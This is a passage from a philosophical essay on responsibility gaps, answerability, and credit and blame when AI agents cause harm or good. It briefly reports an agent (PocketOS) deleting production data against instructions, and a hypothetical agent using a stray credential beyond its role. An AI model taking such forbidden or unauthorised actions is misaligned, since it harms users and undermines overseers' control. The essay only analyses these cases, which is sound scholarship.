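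Königs does not rule out responsibility gaps, but he thinks that those who believe in them face a dilemma. They might say that a system's autonomy excuses even careless or malicious people, which he finds very implausible. Otherwise, they must describe human conduct that is blameless when an autonomous system causes the damage but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused it. He has not found anyone who describes such conduct.

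One could instead compare the system to a person. By Himmelreich's definition, there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what a machine did but a human who did the same would have been. Königs objects that the answer depends on which human we imagine, because for any action we can invent one person with a good excuse and another with none. That is true, but it is not a strong objection in practice, because we can usually specify an ordinary pilot who knows that the soldiers have surrendered and whom nobody has threatened.

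Königs also asks why a gap would matter. He argues that it would not make developers and users careless, as is commonly feared, because the only people nobody could justly blame or punish would be those who had taken proper care. Sparrow claims that killing enemies with no one responsible is disrespectful. Königs answers that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect, and that an army could express respect in other ways, such as building monuments. He adds that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, using them might be the most respectful choice.

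Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is partly about words, since Königs can say that in some cases nobody is responsible and nothing has gone wrong with our moral practices.

### An older disagreement about responsibility

Himmelreich and Tigard both reject the responsibility gap, but Himmelreich starts with the commander's control over risk, while Tigard, like Strawson, starts with our practices of blaming. Oimann and Tollon trace this difference to the older dispute over whether people's capacities or those practices determine who is responsible. They call the debate over AI "old wine in new bottles" and think it has made little progress because people on each side rarely engage with the other's assumptions.

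Small children would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Himmelreich can easily explain this by pointing out that they lack the relevant capacities. A follower of Strawson has to say that blame must be fitting as well as common, and then explain what makes it fitting. Oimann and Tollon suggest that the philosopher Michael McKenna's theory, on which being responsible and holding someone responsible depend on each other, could reconcile the two approaches. They also want philosophers to examine particular systems, since the literature has mostly discussed weapons and cars in general terms.

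If they are right, more facts about AI will not settle the whole dispute. But the choice of theory matters mainly when everyone took reasonable care and someone still wants to assign blame. When people have been careless, both approaches will usually lead to blaming the same people.

Gogoshin also thinks the problem is not unique to AI, but accepts that there are gaps and argues that we should pay more attention to the people and agendas behind AI.

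### Small faults and large harms

Suppose a hospital clerk forgets to remove one permission from an agent, which then destroys thousands of patient records. If we trace the blame back to the clerk, we find only a moment's forgetfulness. It would be unfair to blame her in proportion to the harm, but her fault deserves perhaps a mild rebuke, which the patients may find far too little. According to Vallor and Vierkant, the philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs and others raise a version of this objection against Nyholm. If many people each made a tiny contribution, punishing any of them for the result looks disproportionate.

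A defender of tracing can accept that the clerk deserves only mild blame. Even where no AI is involved, people often deserve only mild blame for serious harm, as when a driver glances at his phone and kills a cyclist. If Zimmerman is right about consequences, the number of lost records does not affect how much blame the clerk deserves. Königs uses the term "gap" only when responsibility disappears completely, not when it is only reduced.

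Small lapses can also be more serious than they look. Forgetting to lock a gun cabinet takes no more inattention than forgetting to lock a bicycle, but it is a worse fault because more is at stake. Forgetting to restrict access to patient records is more like forgetting to lock the gun cabinet. If one forgotten permission was enough to destroy the records, the people who designed the hospital's system are probably more to blame than the clerk.

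*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* argues that in a system of many agents that make their own decisions, there may be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human. It therefore calls the search for a human scapegoat "too simplistic", though it accepts that people could be blamed for negligence. If one company built the whole system, we can blame it for making the decisions impossible to trace. But agents with different owners may interact in ways that nobody arranged, and if each owner took reasonable care, tracing a decision may reveal no fault.

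### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how blame can fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. She calls this a moral crumple zone, because the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised. They stalled the aircraft, and much of the blame fell on them.

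Tesla's statement that the customer is always in control raises the same worry. Nyholm accepts that a driver who actively supervises the car can be the one responsible. But he reports an argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that, if accidents are rare, it is unfair to expect people to stay alert enough to prevent them. A driver might then be formally able to take over but have no fair chance to do so.

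This objection is about blaming the wrong person, and the best reply is that careful tracing would avoid that mistake by identifying who had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm. For Flight 447, that means looking beyond the pilots to the people who decided how the automation would hand over control and how airlines would train their crews. Elish's complaint makes most sense if other people deserved more of the blame.

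In practice, however, the last human choice is the easiest to find, and Calderonio's emphasis on the "last relevant will" could worsen the tendency to blame whoever made it. Blame can even shift to the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors reassign an AI system's share of the fault, notes that victims who are assigned some of it receive less compensation. Suppose an employer requires a junior employee to approve two hundred agent actions an hour, and one proves disastrous. She approved it, but she had eighteen seconds to read each request and could not slow the work down. Most of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace and counted her approval as a safeguard.

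## The view that someone must answer even without fault

Sometimes people look carefully for fault and find none. Suppose a dentist uses an AI agent to manage her appointments. She chose a product with a good record, tested it on invented patients, gave it access only to the diary and checked its log every evening. The companies behind the agent were just as careful. One afternoon the agent misreads a message and cancels an urgent appointment, and by the next morning the patient is in hospital with a spreading infection.

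Nobody was negligent, so nobody seems to be to blame. But if the patient rang to ask what happened and the dentist replied, "It had nothing to do with me," most people would think badly of the dentist. Several philosophers have tried to explain what she owes the patient and why she owes it even if she is blameless.

### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams called what such a driver feels agent-regret. Passers-by may be horrified too, but the driver wishes that he had not been the one to do it, and he wants to make amends if he can. His friends will rightly tell him that he couldn't have helped it, but they would be disturbed if he agreed at once and went back to work.

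A feeling does not prove that anyone owes anything, so Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the driver to make a claim about responsibility, meaning answerability rather than blameworthiness. Others can ask an answerable person to justify what she did, not just to report it as an eyewitness would. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability because neither condition requires fault. It differs from strict liability in law because a careful person can still escape blame by showing that she took care.

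Kiener's argument for this begins with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has reason to take his children to the beach today but fails to, he then has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow, making it up to them in some other way or at least apologising. This holds even if he had a good excuse for not going.

Kiener applies the idea to the driver's obligation to guard against accidents. The driver took every reasonable precaution to keep pedestrians safe, but the precautions failed. Kiener works out the next best thing from what the driver must not do. The driver must not dismiss the death as bad luck that does not concern him, because that would disrespect the parents and harm them further. He avoids this by answering to them, which means acknowledging his part, explaining what precautions he took and assuring them that he takes the safety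 of others seriously. Kiener thinks the parents can demand this even if they already know all the facts.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, and admits that the argument is not conclusive. Its weakest step is the move from the father in Gardner's example to the driver. The father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver did everything that anyone could reasonably ask. If the driver's obligation was only to take care, he has met it, and there is no next best thing for him to do. Kiener therefore needs the obligation to aim also at the pedestrians' safety, so that it can go unmet even when the driver has taken care.

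The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement of his and gives him no reason to act differently in future. On that view, the driver might owe the parents only the compassion that any decent person would show. But the parents seem to have a right to make the driver account for himself, which they do not have against a sympathetic bystander. Whether we should call this responsibility is partly a question about words.

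Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treats a duty of care and an obligation to justify one's conduct as separate dimensions of responsibility. Kiener in effect connects them by holding that a person who had the duty and still caused the harm must then justify their conduct.

### Too many people to ask

An autonomous lorry has no driver, so Kiener looks for people in a position similar to a driver's. He imagines Carol, who develops a vehicle's software, and Dan, who operates the vehicle. In one version, an anomaly in Carol's software and a setting that Dan chose would each have been enough to cause the crash, although both took care. Each could object that the vehicle would have crashed anyway. Kiener thinks both must answer, since neither person's involvement excuses the other.

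In another version, Carol and Dan's contributions are both needed to cause the crash. Carol's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. We can suppose that the shop never mentioned the poor grip, so Dan was not careless. Theories of causation differ on whether each person contributed more or less than in the first version. Kiener thinks the size of their contributions could affect how strong each person's duty to answer is and whom the victims should approach first, but not whether Carol and Dan are answerable. He exempts only people whose contribution never took effect. For example, if Dan's settings cause the crash, Carol need not answer for a fault in her backup system that would otherwise have caused it.

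Everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the risks that normally go with it, and each role adds more specific obligations. Testers must try unusual conditions, interface designers must make warnings clear, and users must stay within the prescribed limits. So when a system does harm, many people will have contributed to a kind of harm they were obliged to guard against. Kiener calls this responsibility abundance, and thinks it describes the problem with AI better than a responsibility gap does.

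How abundant responsibility is depends on how we describe the harm. The dentist had to guard against lost appointments, so she is answerable for this one. Suppose the agent had instead worked out from the diary which patients were having an affair and written to their spouses. Described broadly, this is a breach of privacy, which she certainly had to guard against, but nobody would have thought of this particular breach. Kiener uses broad descriptions, such as hitting a pedestrian or misdiagnosing a patient, but gives no rule for choosing how broad the description should be. If it is narrow, his argument would not cover errors of a kind that nobody could have expected, which are the most plausible cases of a responsibility gap.

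When many people must answer for the same outcome, a different problem arises. Kiener writes that "we cannot use what we have", because we lack the means to make everyone answer and it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

He may be exaggerating the injustice. The patient turns to the dentist because she is the dentist's patient, just as the rental firms turned to Crane. The dentist can then question the company that sold her the agent. The dilemma is more serious for a pedestrian, who had no dealings with any of the people who made or operated the vehicle that hit him.

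### Taking responsibility by choice

Kiener (2022) argued that people can voluntarily make themselves answerable for what an AI system did by declaring that they take responsibility, much as a patient gives a surgeon permission by consenting. They can do this before or after the harm.

Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that a commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she accepted it. If she was not at fault, accepting blame cannot make it fitting, just as announcing that she is worthy of hatred would not make her so.

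Critics of such proposals reply that a declaration can't make someone answerable who wasn't already, either. Kiener can respond that, under strict answerability, the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others. By stepping forward, she allows people to hold her answerable without unfairly singling her out.

A voluntary system is weak because the people with the most to answer for have the most reason to keep quiet. Others may volunteer under pressure. For example, an employer could write the declaration into the contract of a junior employee who approves two hundred agent actions an hour, so that by signing she agrees to be the moral crumple zone.

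### Parents, employers and programmers

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, begins with people who already answer for others. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would be missing something about being parents, even though they did not pour the gravy.

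Goetze's explanation is moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Parents have shaped the child who pours the gravy. An employee cannot clearly separate herself from her company, so she might apologise for pollution she had no direct part in. Even Williams's driver is entangled with his own past self, since he may wonder what he could have done differently. Entanglement gives people reason to take on some of a wrongdoer's duties, such as apologising and making amends. This reason is stronger the more central the connection is to who they are, so parents usually have more reason than citizens whose country does wrong.

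On this account, developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the rewards and decide when training has succeeded. They are also well placed to correct mistakes. If a military drone kills a child, Goetze thinks its developers may owe the family an apology, compensation or an explanation, even if they are not to blame. They should also change the system, or perhaps give up military work.

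Entanglement suits developers better than users. Goetze includes users because they help determine a system's inputs, but the dentist did nothing comparable to raising a child. Identity is also an odd measure of what people owe, because an engineer who works only for the money would owe the victims less than a colleague who sees the job as part of who they are.

The dentist is more like an employer. If a human receptionist had cancelled the appointment by mistake, the dentist would still have to answer to the patient, because she runs the practice and gave the receptionist the job. She might also be legally required to pay. The same reasons apply when she gives the job to an agent. But the receptionist could also have answered for herself, which the agent cannot do, so more of the answering falls to the dentist.

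### Duties to put things right

Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University, emphasises correction. According to Pusan National University (2025), Noh criticises theories that base responsibility on human capacities such as intention and free will. *Beyond the Responsibility Gap* (2025) describes the alternative, in which responsibility extends across programmers, manufacturers, users and the system itself, each with duties that fit its functional role. These include monitoring the system, modifying a model that makes errors and taking a faulty system out of use. People can have such duties even if their own contribution was morally neutral.

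So after the cancelled appointment, the dentist should stop the agent from handling urgent cases and report the error, and the developer should try to correct it. Dividing the duties this way avoids much of Kiener's dilemma, because nobody has to choose one person to answer for the rest. Noh accepts that it is still hard to assign the duties in a complex system and to make sure people carry them out.

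Most of these duties protect future patients and do little for the one in hospital. People with no connection to the harm can also have them. An engineer who joins the developer a week later may have to help correct the model, but the patient cannot ask her to account for what happened. Corrective duties therefore add to answerability but cannot replace it.

### What answering can and cannot do

In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can attribute to people and how much people should bear according to robust intuitions. Whether answering closes a gap therefore depends on what those intuitions are. The dentist's patient may want only an apology and an honest account. The families of the surrendered soldiers in Sparrow's example would probably want much more, and a commander who told them he had done his best might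 make them angrier.

Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only if responsibility is missing and we need it. He argues that a fair system of answering would encourage care and build trust, and he challenges his opponents to explain what blame would add. He would still allow blame when someone's answers reveal a fault.

Blame adds condemnation, among other things. A victim may want others to recognise that somebody wronged her, and an explanation does not give her that recognition. But if everyone took proper care, perhaps nobody did wrong her, and then condemning someone would be a mistake. Strict answerability leaves the blame gap open in such cases, but it gives victims something they can fairly claim. It does not remove Danaher's worry about scapegoats, because the person who steps forward to answer is an easy target, as Crane found.

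The burden on a careful user looks light. When she was clearly not at fault, Kiener thinks she can simply say that she did her best and that the failure was beyond her control. She does not have to explain how the model works. That matters for the dentist, who does not know why the agent misread the message and can only justify having trusted it with the diary. It seems fair to ask this of someone who chose to use the agent and benefits from it, especially when the patient has borne nearly all the harm. It is less fair to ask it of an employee who had no choice about using the agent.

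Larger organisations may find the burden heavier. A company whose agents deal with a million people could owe thousands of answers a week, and would be tempted to have an agent write them. An apology that no one at the organisation has read would not give the patient the recognition Kiener thinks she is owed.

### Pride without credit

Kiener's argument has no direct counterpart for praise, because it starts from precautions that failed. In the mirror case, the data survived, so the founder has no next best thing to do.

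Agent-regret seems to have a positive counterpart. Suppose a driver pulls over to check a noise, and his parked lorry happens to stop a runaway car before it reaches a child. He will be glad in a way that a bystander is not, and the parents may well thank him, but it would be ridiculous for him to boast. In the same way, the founder can be glad that it was his agent that saved the data.

Goetze allows for credit as well as gladness. If a dog rescues a stranger from a wild animal, its owner may receive something like praise, and developers whose systems do good deserve some credit, "like proud parents of exemplary children". But parents have usually spent years raising the child, so they have earned part of the credit through their own effort. Someone who bought the dog the day before the rescue has earned none, though she can still be proud of it, as supporters are proud of a football team.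 The founder's pride in his agent would be similar.

The founder also could not gain credit by claiming it. Kiener's objection to volunteering for blame applies equally to volunteering for praise, since a declaration cannot make anyone deserve either. We may admire a person who comes forward after a harm because she sacrifices something by doing so, but claiming praise usually requires no sacrifice.

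People can still have to answer for a success. The founder owes his customers an honest account of the rescue, in which he mentions the unsecured token and admits that most of the credit isn't his. Goetze worries that computing professionals will use the uncertainty about responsibility to accept praise for their systems while refusing to repair the harm. Professionals who claim a system's successes because they built it can hardly deny any connection with its failures.

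## The view that the AI system itself can be blamed or praised

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, yet the law never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the case from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and both think it suggests that the company itself was responsible, over and above the people who worked for it.

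If a company can be blameworthy despite having no feelings of its own, perhaps an AI agent can be too. Matthias largely assumed that machines are not responsible, and Sparrow argued that they cannot be responsible because they cannot suffer.

### Companies as a model

List argues that companies and AI systems can both be agents in a modest sense. Each has states that represent how things are, other states that set its goals, and the ability to act on both. But a dog is an agent in this sense too. To be responsible, an agent must also meet three conditions:

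1. **Moral agency:** it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
2. **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
3. **Control:** it can choose between its options.

List does not count consciousness among the conditions for responsibility, though he thinks it matters for whether a being has moral rights of its own. Well-run companies show moral agency through their compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge a company's decisions and get reasons in reply. List sees no reason in principle why engineers could not build an AI system that does the same, but in 2021 he thought none yet did.

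List argues that what matters is whether a company as a whole responds to moral reasons, even if it does so only because its staff do. This shows that a responsible agent need not be a human being, but not that there can be responsibility with no conscious beings involved. A company can draw on the understanding of members who have felt guilt and been wronged, whereas software has no members.

Current models can argue fluently about ethics, but that may not be enough to make them open to blame or praise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints rather than one stable one, and it finds evidence against crediting them with robust moral competence. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model does not own its outputs as commitments, that reasons do not guide them, and that picking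 at random among probable words is not making a choice.

The PocketOS agent arguably met the conditions of knowledge and control. It had reportedly been told not to touch production, and it could have stopped to ask. Afterwards it could list the rules it had broken. But moral agency also requires an agent to act on its judgements about right and wrong, and this agent did not. One lapse doesn't prove that it lacked the capacity to do so, since people also break rules they understand.

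### The ruthless taxi

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) require less of a blameworthy agent than List does. They focus on whether an action reveals something bad about the agent that makes disapproval fitting. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Turning round would take time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. We would call Travis ruthless. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and information, does the same.

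On the theory they adopt, Travis is blameworthy because his lack of any desire to avoid killing people explains what he did. They argue that Tesber can have desires too. On one account, to desire something is to have a learning system that tends to produce a reward signal when it represents that thing as having happened. Reinforcement learning works this way. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, in which case it would have stopped. By the same reasoning, a healthcare robot that acts from a desire to relieve suffering shows some good will and is praiseworthy for it.

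The designers could easily have prevented the death, which is also an excellent reason to blame them. Altehenger and colleagues accept that the designers may be blameworthy as well as the taxi. They also accept that the kind of blame they have in mind for the taxi does not justify punishment or create a duty to explain. It would give the dead man's family little more than a judgement on the taxi.

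In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) objects that a system without feelings cannot value anything, and that nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it. The second claim seems too strong, since a person born unable to feel physical pain can know that it is wrong to hurt others, though such a person can draw on other feelings, such as grief and fear. Altehenger and colleagues deny that desire or good will requires feeling, so the dispute depends partly on what desires are.

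Hakli and Mäkelä raise a different objection. Engineers give a robot its goals, so the robot resembles a person whom someone has manipulated into wanting bad things. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would still be ruthless if wicked neuroscientists had made him so, though that history might make it unfair to punish him.

Their theory also applies to the mirror case, in which the agent used a stray token to save the company's data. The agent deserves some praise if something like concern for the customers explains the rescue, but much less if it tries to repair every fault it meets. We cannot tell from the result alone which explanation is right.

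### What blaming a machine could achieve

In a companion paper, *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask whether it makes sense to blame a system even if it does not deserve blame. They go through the functions blame serves for us and ask how many it would still serve when directed at a system. They do not discuss praise, but most of these functions have a counterpart in praise.

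**Retribution** does not apply to a system that cannot suffer, and Altehenger and Menges doubt that making the guilty suffer is valuable anyway. Nor does it make sense to reward a system because it deserves to benefit, since it cannot enjoy the reward.

**Changing behaviour** works better. Supervisors could review people's complaints and reprogram the system, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. Unlike a person, a well-designed system would not relapse through weakness of will or blame its accusers. Praise can work the same way, since developers already train models on people's approval. But if the founder in the mirror case rewarded his agent for the rescue, he could make it more likely to use any token it finds.

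Blame can also start a **conversation** about what was wrong. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems can take part as a human wrongdoer would, but people can learn from discussing a wrong without the wrongdoer, as they do when they discuss the crimes of slaveholders who died long ago. Praise can also start a conversation, such as one among the founder's staff about whether the agent should have corrected the clean-up job or woken somebody up.

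**Protest** doesn't require its target to understand it. When pedestrians condemn a self-driving car for putting speed before their safety, they are telling other people that pedestrians deserve better. Praise has no real equivalent, because no one is mistreated in a rescue.

Blame also signals what the blamer values. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a diner who objects shows solidarity with the customers who had to wait. Praise signals values too, but less convincingly when the speaker profits from it, as when a company praises its own agent for honesty.

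Finally, blame helps people **manage relationships**. Donors may give less to a charity that misuses their money, and users may stop relying on an agent that ignores their priorities. Similarly, praise can involve trusting an agent with more work, although one lucky rescue would be a poor reason to give it more access.

Altehenger and Menges conclude only that we have some reason to blame AI systems, and that other reasons may outweigh it. Even this conclusion may be too strong. The pedestrians could just as well protest against the people who set the car's priorities, and those people could understand the protest. We also would not normally say that office workers blame an unreliable lift when they stop using it.

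### Retraining and apologies

Suppose that, after the PocketOS deletion, a developer trains its next model to ask before deleting anything. The blame has changed how the developer's models behave, but only through its staff, who read the complaints, accepted them and decided what to change. The model itself did not respond to blame, just as a car does not respond to a complaint about its brakes when a mechanic repairs them.

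*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares assigning responsibility in society to credit assignment in machine learning, which means working out which parts of a system contributed to a success or failure and adjusting them. Such adjustment can work even if no part deserves praise or blame. A person who takes blame seriously also considers whether the complaint is justified and can reject it if it isn't, whereas a model trained on unfair complaints may simply learn from them.

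An agent that remembers past interactions could come closer to being open to blame. If it were told that it had no right to use the token, it might recognise the reason, stop using credentials it happens to find, and apply the lesson in later tasks. The case for blaming it would be stronger if it also defended itself when it did have permission. Retraining raises a further difficulty because the successor may not be the same agent that did the harm, although a company still owes its debts after its staff have been replaced.

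A sincere apology admits a fault and commits the speaker to doing better. The PocketOS agent's list of broken rules had the form of an admission, but it did not bind the agent the next time someone used it. Altehenger and Menges argue that current language models cannot explain how they reached their decisions, and they find it unclear whether such models can ask for forgiveness. One test would be to accuse an agent of a deletion it did not carry out. If it apologises just as fully, it is responding to the accusation and not to anything it did wrong.

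### Duties that society assigns

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* rejects the assumption behind all of this, that we must first find out what a system is like. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers because they are useful, and argues that a society can confer some of them without the others. A society could, for example, make an agent liable to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly describes agency as a status that people confer within their own practices, not a capacity that a system has or lacks.

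Maritime law offers a precedent. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it causes harm, requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not help, because the sponsor is dead. If the agent had registered and held its own funds, a court could seize them or cut off the agent's access to other systems.

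The paper argues that sanctions can be useful even if an agent doesn't mind them, because an agent with property has something to lose, and sanctions can also correct a faulty agent or remove it from use. Deterrence would work only if the agent's goals made it avoid losing money, but seizing its funds could compensate the victim either way. A greater difficulty is that an agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start another to escape its debts. The paper therefore argues that agents should have identities they cannot easily shed.

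Most people would call this liability rather than blameworthiness, because they don't think the ship deserves to be sold. The paper would reply that there is no fact about responsibility beyond what communities find it useful to assign. List resists that kind of reasoning, pointing out that a hurricane does not become responsible just because blaming it would fill a gap in responsibility. A pragmatist can answer that blaming a hurricane is useless. But punishing an innocent person can be useful, for instance to calm an angry public, and it is hard to explain why that is wrong without saying that the person did not deserve it.

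The paper has less to offer on praise. It suggests that people might respect an AI system for performing its agreed role exceptionally well. The agent in the mirror case would probably not qualify, because it saved the data by going beyond its role.

### Whether blaming the agent excuses its makers

Wasserziehr's worry about creators hiding behind a humanised machine has also come up in lawmaking. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers who wanted this status were trying to absolve themselves.

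List replies that directors remain responsible for their own part in what a company does, even though the company is a legal person, and that people would likewise remain responsible for operating, authorising or designing an AI system. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives were fit to be held responsible. Da Silva (2022) challenges this condition in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*. Altehenger and Menges concede that we should sometimes blame only the designer or the company. But they think it can make sense to blame the system when no human is at fault, or when the culprit is out of reach and a victim needs support at once.

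They are right that blaming an agent need not reduce anyone else's blame. Crane publicised his agent's "confession" and still held Cursor and Railway responsible.

Compensating victims is a more serious problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with and that capped the owner's losses. A company could give each risky agent a small fund, keep the profits and leave victims to share whatever was in the fund. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require a fund large enough to cover the possible harm or hold the company liable for whatever the fund didn't cover.

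### Whether praising the agent takes credit from people

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that the victory had the essential features of an achievement and belonged directly to the system. But on the theory it uses, achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities, so AlphaGo's may have lacked that kind of value. Perhaps we can admire a brilliant move without thinking that the player deserves praise.

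Praising AlphaGo is compatible with crediting its developers for building a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, though they cannot claim to have thought of its moves, just as a teacher cannot claim to have thought of a pupil's. Lee later retired, blaming such programs for weakening his will to play. In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan argues that little in the nature of these programs threatens the achievements we value, but that they may make it harder for people with fewer advantages to excel.

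Praising a system can deprive people of recognition when it is scarce, as when a prize has only one winner. Otherwise, a user has less claim to credit because she left the work to the agent, not because anyone praised the agent. If we all agreed that the agent in the mirror case deserved no praise, the founder would not deserve more praise as a result.

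## The view that users keep the blame but lose the credit

A person who leaves her work to a machine usually has a weaker claim to credit for the result. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an employee of Google DeepMind, the company that built the program, placed its stones on the board. In an interview with Big Think, Nyholm points out that this man did not understand the program's strategy and did not need to play well. Nobody gave him any credit for the win. Nyholm expects many more people to end up in similar jobs.

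### What makes something an achievement

In 2021 Nyholm and Danaher called this kind of loss an achievement gap. It opens when people can no longer accomplish something through their work that they could accomplish before. Their account, as summarised by Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, says that four things determine how much of an achievement a result is:

1. **Value:** how good the result is.
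2. **Contribution:** how far the person caused it, as opposed to being lucky.
3. **Cost:** how much effort, time or stress she put into it.
4. **Voluntariness:** how freely she took it on.

We have to weigh these together, since a lot of one can make up for having little of another. For example, a gifted mathematician may find an important proof in an afternoon.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that when a machine takes over the main work, many people are left with the less valuable tasks of maintaining it or following its instructions. The machine also takes over the steps that connected them to the product, and it reduces the effort involved, which is usually why the company bought it. Automation has less effect on whether people work voluntarily, because most already worked mainly for the money.

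When someone chooses to use an AI agent, her results may be more valuable than ever, but her part in them is smaller and demands less of her. Even so, she need not sacrifice less overall. Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, discuss ways of boosting people's motivation, and argue that effort is only one kind of sacrifice among many and that people can trade one kind for another. An engineer who lets an agent write the routine code and spends the weeks she saves on a harder part of the design may deserve as much praise as before.

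### The argument for an asymmetry

Danaher and Nyholm later joined a larger group that compared credit with blame. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, a 2023 article, discuss text produced with language models, but their argument also fits agents:

1. A person can deserve blame for a bad result that she did not intend, if she was reckless or negligent. She need not have put any skill or effort into it.
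2. A person deserves credit for a good result only if she made an effort, showed talent or sacrificed something to bring it about.
3. Someone who delegates a task to an AI system can still be careless, but she needs much less effort, talent or sacrifice to get a good result.
4. So she can deserve blame when the result is bad but little credit when it is good.

Suppose a journalist gives a language model one sentence of instructions and publishes the article it writes. She deserves little credit for the writing if it is excellent, but if the article falsely accuses a named person of fraud, she can't defend herself by saying that she hardly worked on it. This argument is about what she deserves; how the public would judge her is a question for experiments.

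The first two steps are equally plausible without AI. The third is the most open to attack because it assumes that delegating a task leaves the user's blame roughly unchanged. Matthias would say that a user who can't control or predict an agent's actions loses the blame as well as the credit. If her lack of control is a reason to deny her credit, the argument needs to explain why it doesn't also excuse her from blame.

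Tracing provides an answer, since a careless user did have control before the agent started. But then we should be able to trace credit the same way, and sometimes we can. Suppose a hospital pharmacist spends a month writing instructions and test cases so that an agent will catch dangerous drug combinations, and it catches one while she is asleep. She had no more control at that moment than Crane had during the deletion, but she deserves credit because she had worked to make the agent catch such combinations.

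Users who delegate a task can therefore still deserve credit for an earlier choice, but often they have made no choice that merits it. A user can be careless in a moment and without noticing, but few users spend a month preparing. The asymmetry is best understood as a claim about typical users, and it does not mean that they always keep the blame. The dentist whose agent cancelled an urgent appointment deserved no blame, because she had taken every reasonable precaution.

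### Luck and the mirror case

The mirror case seems to illustrate the asymmetry, since Crane's carelessness is enough to blame him, while the same conduct earns the founder hardly any credit.

But luck might explain these verdicts just as well. The two men took the same risk, and it turned out badly for one and well for the other. If Zimmerman is right about consequences, both men are equally to blame and neither deserves praise. The case is then no evidence about AI and credit, because careless conduct earns no credit with or without AI.

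Suppose instead that results do affect how much blame or praise a person deserves. Crane then deserves blame for his unlucky deletion, and if good luck worked the same way, the founder would deserve praise for his lucky rescue. Hardly anyone will accept that the founder does, so we still need to explain why bad luck can add to blame when good luck adds nothing to his praise.

One explanation is that leaving the token lying about was careless because it risked this kind of deletion. The rescue has no such connection with anything good in the founder's conduct, since he did not leave the token there in case an agent needed it to save his company. Good luck can add to praise when the person was aiming at the good result. If a woman jumps into a river to save a child, with little chance of success, and reaches him only because the current happens to carry him towards her, she is very lucky, but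 we praise her for the rescue because she took the risk in order to save him.

We can also separate luck from delegation by changing one at a time. If the founder had no agent and accidentally corrected the clean-up job by mistyping a command, he would earn no credit. If he had instead bought an agent that finds ninety-nine out of every hundred such faults, the rescue would not be a matter of luck, but he would still earn little credit, apart from some for buying a good product. Either luck or delegation alone is enough to leave him with little or no credit, and the mirror case involves both, so it is weaker evidence for the asymmetry than it first appears.

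A founder who took ordinary care would be a better test. He would deserve no blame if his agent did harm that he could not reasonably have prevented, and little praise if it saved the company, so the two verdicts are symmetrical. People deserve blame when they fall below the ordinary standard of care, but they usually deserve praise only when they rise above it. An agent gives its user many chances to fall below that standard, while doing much of the work that might have earned her praise. This creates the asymmetry between blame and credit, which would exist even if luck never affected what anyone deserved.

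### Why praise is not just the reverse of blame

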